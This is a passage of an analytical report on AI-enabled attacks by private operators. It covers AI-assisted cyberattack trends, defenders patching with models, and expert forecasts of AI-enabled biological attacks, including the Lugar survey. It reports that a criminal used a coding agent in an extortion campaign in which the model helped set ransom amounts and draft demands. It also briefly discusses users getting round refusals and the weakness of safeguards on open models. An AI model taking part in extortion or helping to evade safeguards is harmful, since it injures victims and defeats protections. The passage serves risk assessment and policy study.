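In the best-known report of a single operator, Anthropic said in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The case suggests that one person with an agent can do work that would once have taken a team, but it is only one case, and it comes from a hosted service.

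In September 2026, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still saw no such rise, but its chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

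These statements are compatible because more attacks can involve AI without the total rising, as with terrorist plots. None of them shows how many attackers were private operators, whose attacks may look much like any others to the victim.

The agency's explanation of the rise is directly relevant to private operators. It attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to hosted ones. It also says the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability beyond a typical attacker's. So far, AI seems to have increased the speed and volume of attacks more than the skill of attackers. The 2025 estimates, in which attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor, may therefore have given them too little weight.

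### What still limits attackers

To make money from breaking into a network, a criminal has to find something the victim will pay for, negotiate, and collect the payment without being identified. Someone who can handle only four negotiations a month gains little by breaking into 20 networks instead of ten. AI can raise this limit as well. In the Anthropic case, the model helped choose the ransom amounts and write the demands. Collecting the money still risks identifying the criminal, because payments leave records investigators can follow.

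People who make destructive worms don't face this obstacle because they don't need to be paid, but they also lack the profit motive that makes cyber crime so common. Some people will release worms anyway, as individuals did around 2000, though a worm that wiped hospital computers today would bring a far more serious police response.

Fear of arrest should deter thieves more than it deters attackers who expect to die. A thief wants to stay free to spend the money, and every additional crime is another chance to make a mistake. If each attack carries a 1% chance of being identified, someone who carries out 100 attacks has a 63% chance of being identified at least once. When a thief runs the AI on private hardware, no provider can observe the misuse, but investigators can still use the victim's records and the money trail. The deterrent is much weaker for someone in a country that won't cooperate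 with the victim's police.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, an option with no close equivalent in a stabbing or a shooting. In a two-week trial, AISI used several leading models to search a test version of its research platform for faults. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Software makers are doing this on a much larger scale. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand weaknesses in one month.

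Whether this favours defenders depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs. The NCSC found that attackers still rely on familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many organisations don't install them in time. Dave Chismon, a senior official there, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, while a faulty automatic repair could shut down a company's own systems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the research organisation CNAS, adds that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

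Respondents to the worm survey considered two ways of helping defenders. The developer could keep the model on its own servers with safeguards, or give vetted defenders unrestricted access four months before releasing the weights. The median respondent thought each approach would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but estimates of the reduction varied widely. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, who also have the most to gain from AI help.

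The delay before open models catch up already provides something like the second option. OpenAI gives approved security specialists a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which they may have for four to seven months before private operators can run an equivalent. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. An AI model may find a weakness in hours, but a hospital or factory may have to wait months for a safe time to replace the software that contains it.

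## What experts and forecasters expect

People who answered the worm survey estimated damage from attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Forecasters of biological attacks have the same problem and even fewer past cases to draw on.

### The 2025 survey

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated this chance again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026.

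The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus, and the median forecast was 1.25%. This is surprisingly lower than the 1.5% for the scenario in which AI does well on a test, which should be less dangerous. The medians are probably too rough for the difference to mean much.

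In that scenario, the experts' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments required leading models to stay closed, AI companies defended them against users trying to get round refusals, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. This is encouraging for hosted models, but the first condition rules out private operators of leading models. The 0.4% is therefore not a forecast for a world in which such models are free to download, because only the screening would still apply there.

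Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast may now be lower than 1.5%, because people who see a condition met can decide that it meant less than they had thought. A second survey suggests that something like this happened.

### A forecast with a known answer

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out. The table shows median predictions of the share of novices who would complete the three main tasks.

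| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were so small that the ranking could be partly luck. The virologists' main mistake was to expect AI to raise the success rate of novices in general by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it.

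The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. That was the same as the experts' starting figure in the earlier survey, even though AI had by then matched the virologists on the test. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, these forecasters evidently did not think the test result made the risk five times higher.

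The answers varied widely. A quarter were at or below 0.005% a year, or one outbreak in 20,000 years, and a quarter were at or above 1%, or one a century. The median doesn't show this 200-fold gap. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, so even someone who answered 1% may have thought that lone attackers accounted for very little of that risk.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results of the trial. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised them, although Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters lowered theirs slightly. The range of answers narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so some may have moved towards the group.

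For a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier group gave for a similar scenario. A tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, raised the forecast only about fourfold, as one would expect if forecasters think other barriers remain after the laboratory work.

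Forecasters didn't expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These predictions could be too low or too high, because forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves on tests and overestimated how much it helped novices in the lab.

### Eleven reviewers of one model

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's stage model and supplied their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

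| | Righetti | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, no AI help | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI help | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year with AI help | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The medians are close, but the reviewers' upper limit for the yearly chance with AI help is about a quarter of Righetti's. Each reviewer gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, and the table shows the median of each, so the reviewers' ranges don't show how much they disagreed with each other.

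This agreement is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read Righetti's report, and so had seen his choice of evidence and his numbers, before giving their own estimates. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay near a figure they have just seen. The reviewers also all used the same six factors, so if the model is missing something important, all eleven people's estimates could be missing it too.

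The size of the problem depends on how strongly their errors are related. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, the average of n reviewers is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 11 reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but adding more reviewers would hardly help if it were that high, because the number can never exceed 1/r, or two. Asking people for their estimates before they saw Righetti's would have been a better check.

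The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey isn't fully independent of the model either, because Righetti apparently used it as evidence for some of the factors. The survey Righetti used was also by the institute and had the same numbers of experts and forecasters.

### What the Lugar survey asked in 2005

Some forecasts of this kind have already passed their end dates. The best-known is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Richard Lugar, who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. He asked about four kinds of attack separately. He did not ask for the overall chance of a CBRN attack within five years, though people, including Righetti, often cite the survey as showing that experts put it at 50%.

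| Event | Median for five years | Median for ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack involving a nuclear explosion, anywhere in the world | 10% | 20% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% |
| A terrorist "dirty bomb" affecting a major portion of a city | 25% | 40% |

Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten, without explaining how he got these figures. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that no combination of the averages or medians produces them. One comes close, however. If the four risks were independent, the medians would give

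1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 48%

for five years, and the same calculation gives 67% for ten. Rounded to the nearest ten, these are Lugar's numbers. Yet Lugar himself warned that the risks were not independent, so this formula doesn't apply. If the same conditions made all four attacks more likely, the combined figure would be lower, possibly not much above the 25% for a dirty bomb.

None of the four events happened within five or ten years, and Booker and colleagues found that none had happened by 2024. Smaller plots, such as the Sydney cell's chemical plan in 2017, don't meet the definitions of these events. Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly and that nearly all should have answered below 10%.

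That goes too far, since an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen. In late 2009 Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, joked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be right. But even a combined risk of 50% left an even chance that none of the events would happen in five years. If the five-year medians had continued to apply, the chance of none of the four events happening in the 19 years to 2024 would have been about 8%, assuming independence. The chance of no biological attack would have been 67%. The record is therefore decent evidence against the combined 50% and hardly any against the biological median.

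There are better reasons to distrust the survey. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued and said it was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues also found that about 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. Many respondents probably wrote exactly 50%, and some of them may have meant only that they didn't know. Nobody recorded their reasons, so we can't check.

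Newer surveys ask for ranges and recruit people with proven forecasting records, but they still lack events to check their forecasts against. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, argued that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have never occurred, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The panel thought studying related but more frequent events might help. Asking forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial is one way to do this. The 15 people who predicted the trial best also gave a lower chance of an outbreak, with a median of 0.18% before they knew the results and 0.10% afterwards. But skill at predicting what novices can do with supplied materials may not carry over to predicting who will attack.

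### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur, rather than an estimate of how likely an attack is. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is one of its four authors.

Another, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained some of the thinking to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on advanced AI. The attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge all fell below these thresholds. A computer worm could pass the financial threshold without hurting anyone, as WannaCry roughly did, but it would also have to count as terrorism.

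Casper expects the first major AI-enabled attack to come through the dangers that AI companies and government institutes already test for, which are mainly biological, chemical and cyber. Casper would be wrong if attacks with any weapon count and the first major one uses a bomb, a gun or a vehicle. It could easily use one of these, since most known AI-assisted plots have involved such weapons. That would not refute the nine predictions, which concern only cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

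Casper also thinks the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack using a closed model with good safeguards would refute this, but after a disaster almost everyone will say that the safeguards were poor. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to grade each closed model's safeguards beforehand, for example by how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how quickly its provider closes accounts.

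Even then, the prediction would be right whether the attacker was one person or an organisation like Boko Haram, using a private machine or an ordinary chatbot account. A narrower prediction would be more useful for judging the risk from private operators. For example, a forecaster could predict that the first major attack will come from a lone actor running an open-weight model on private hardware. That prediction would be wrong if the first major attack came from an organised group or from anyone using a hosted account.
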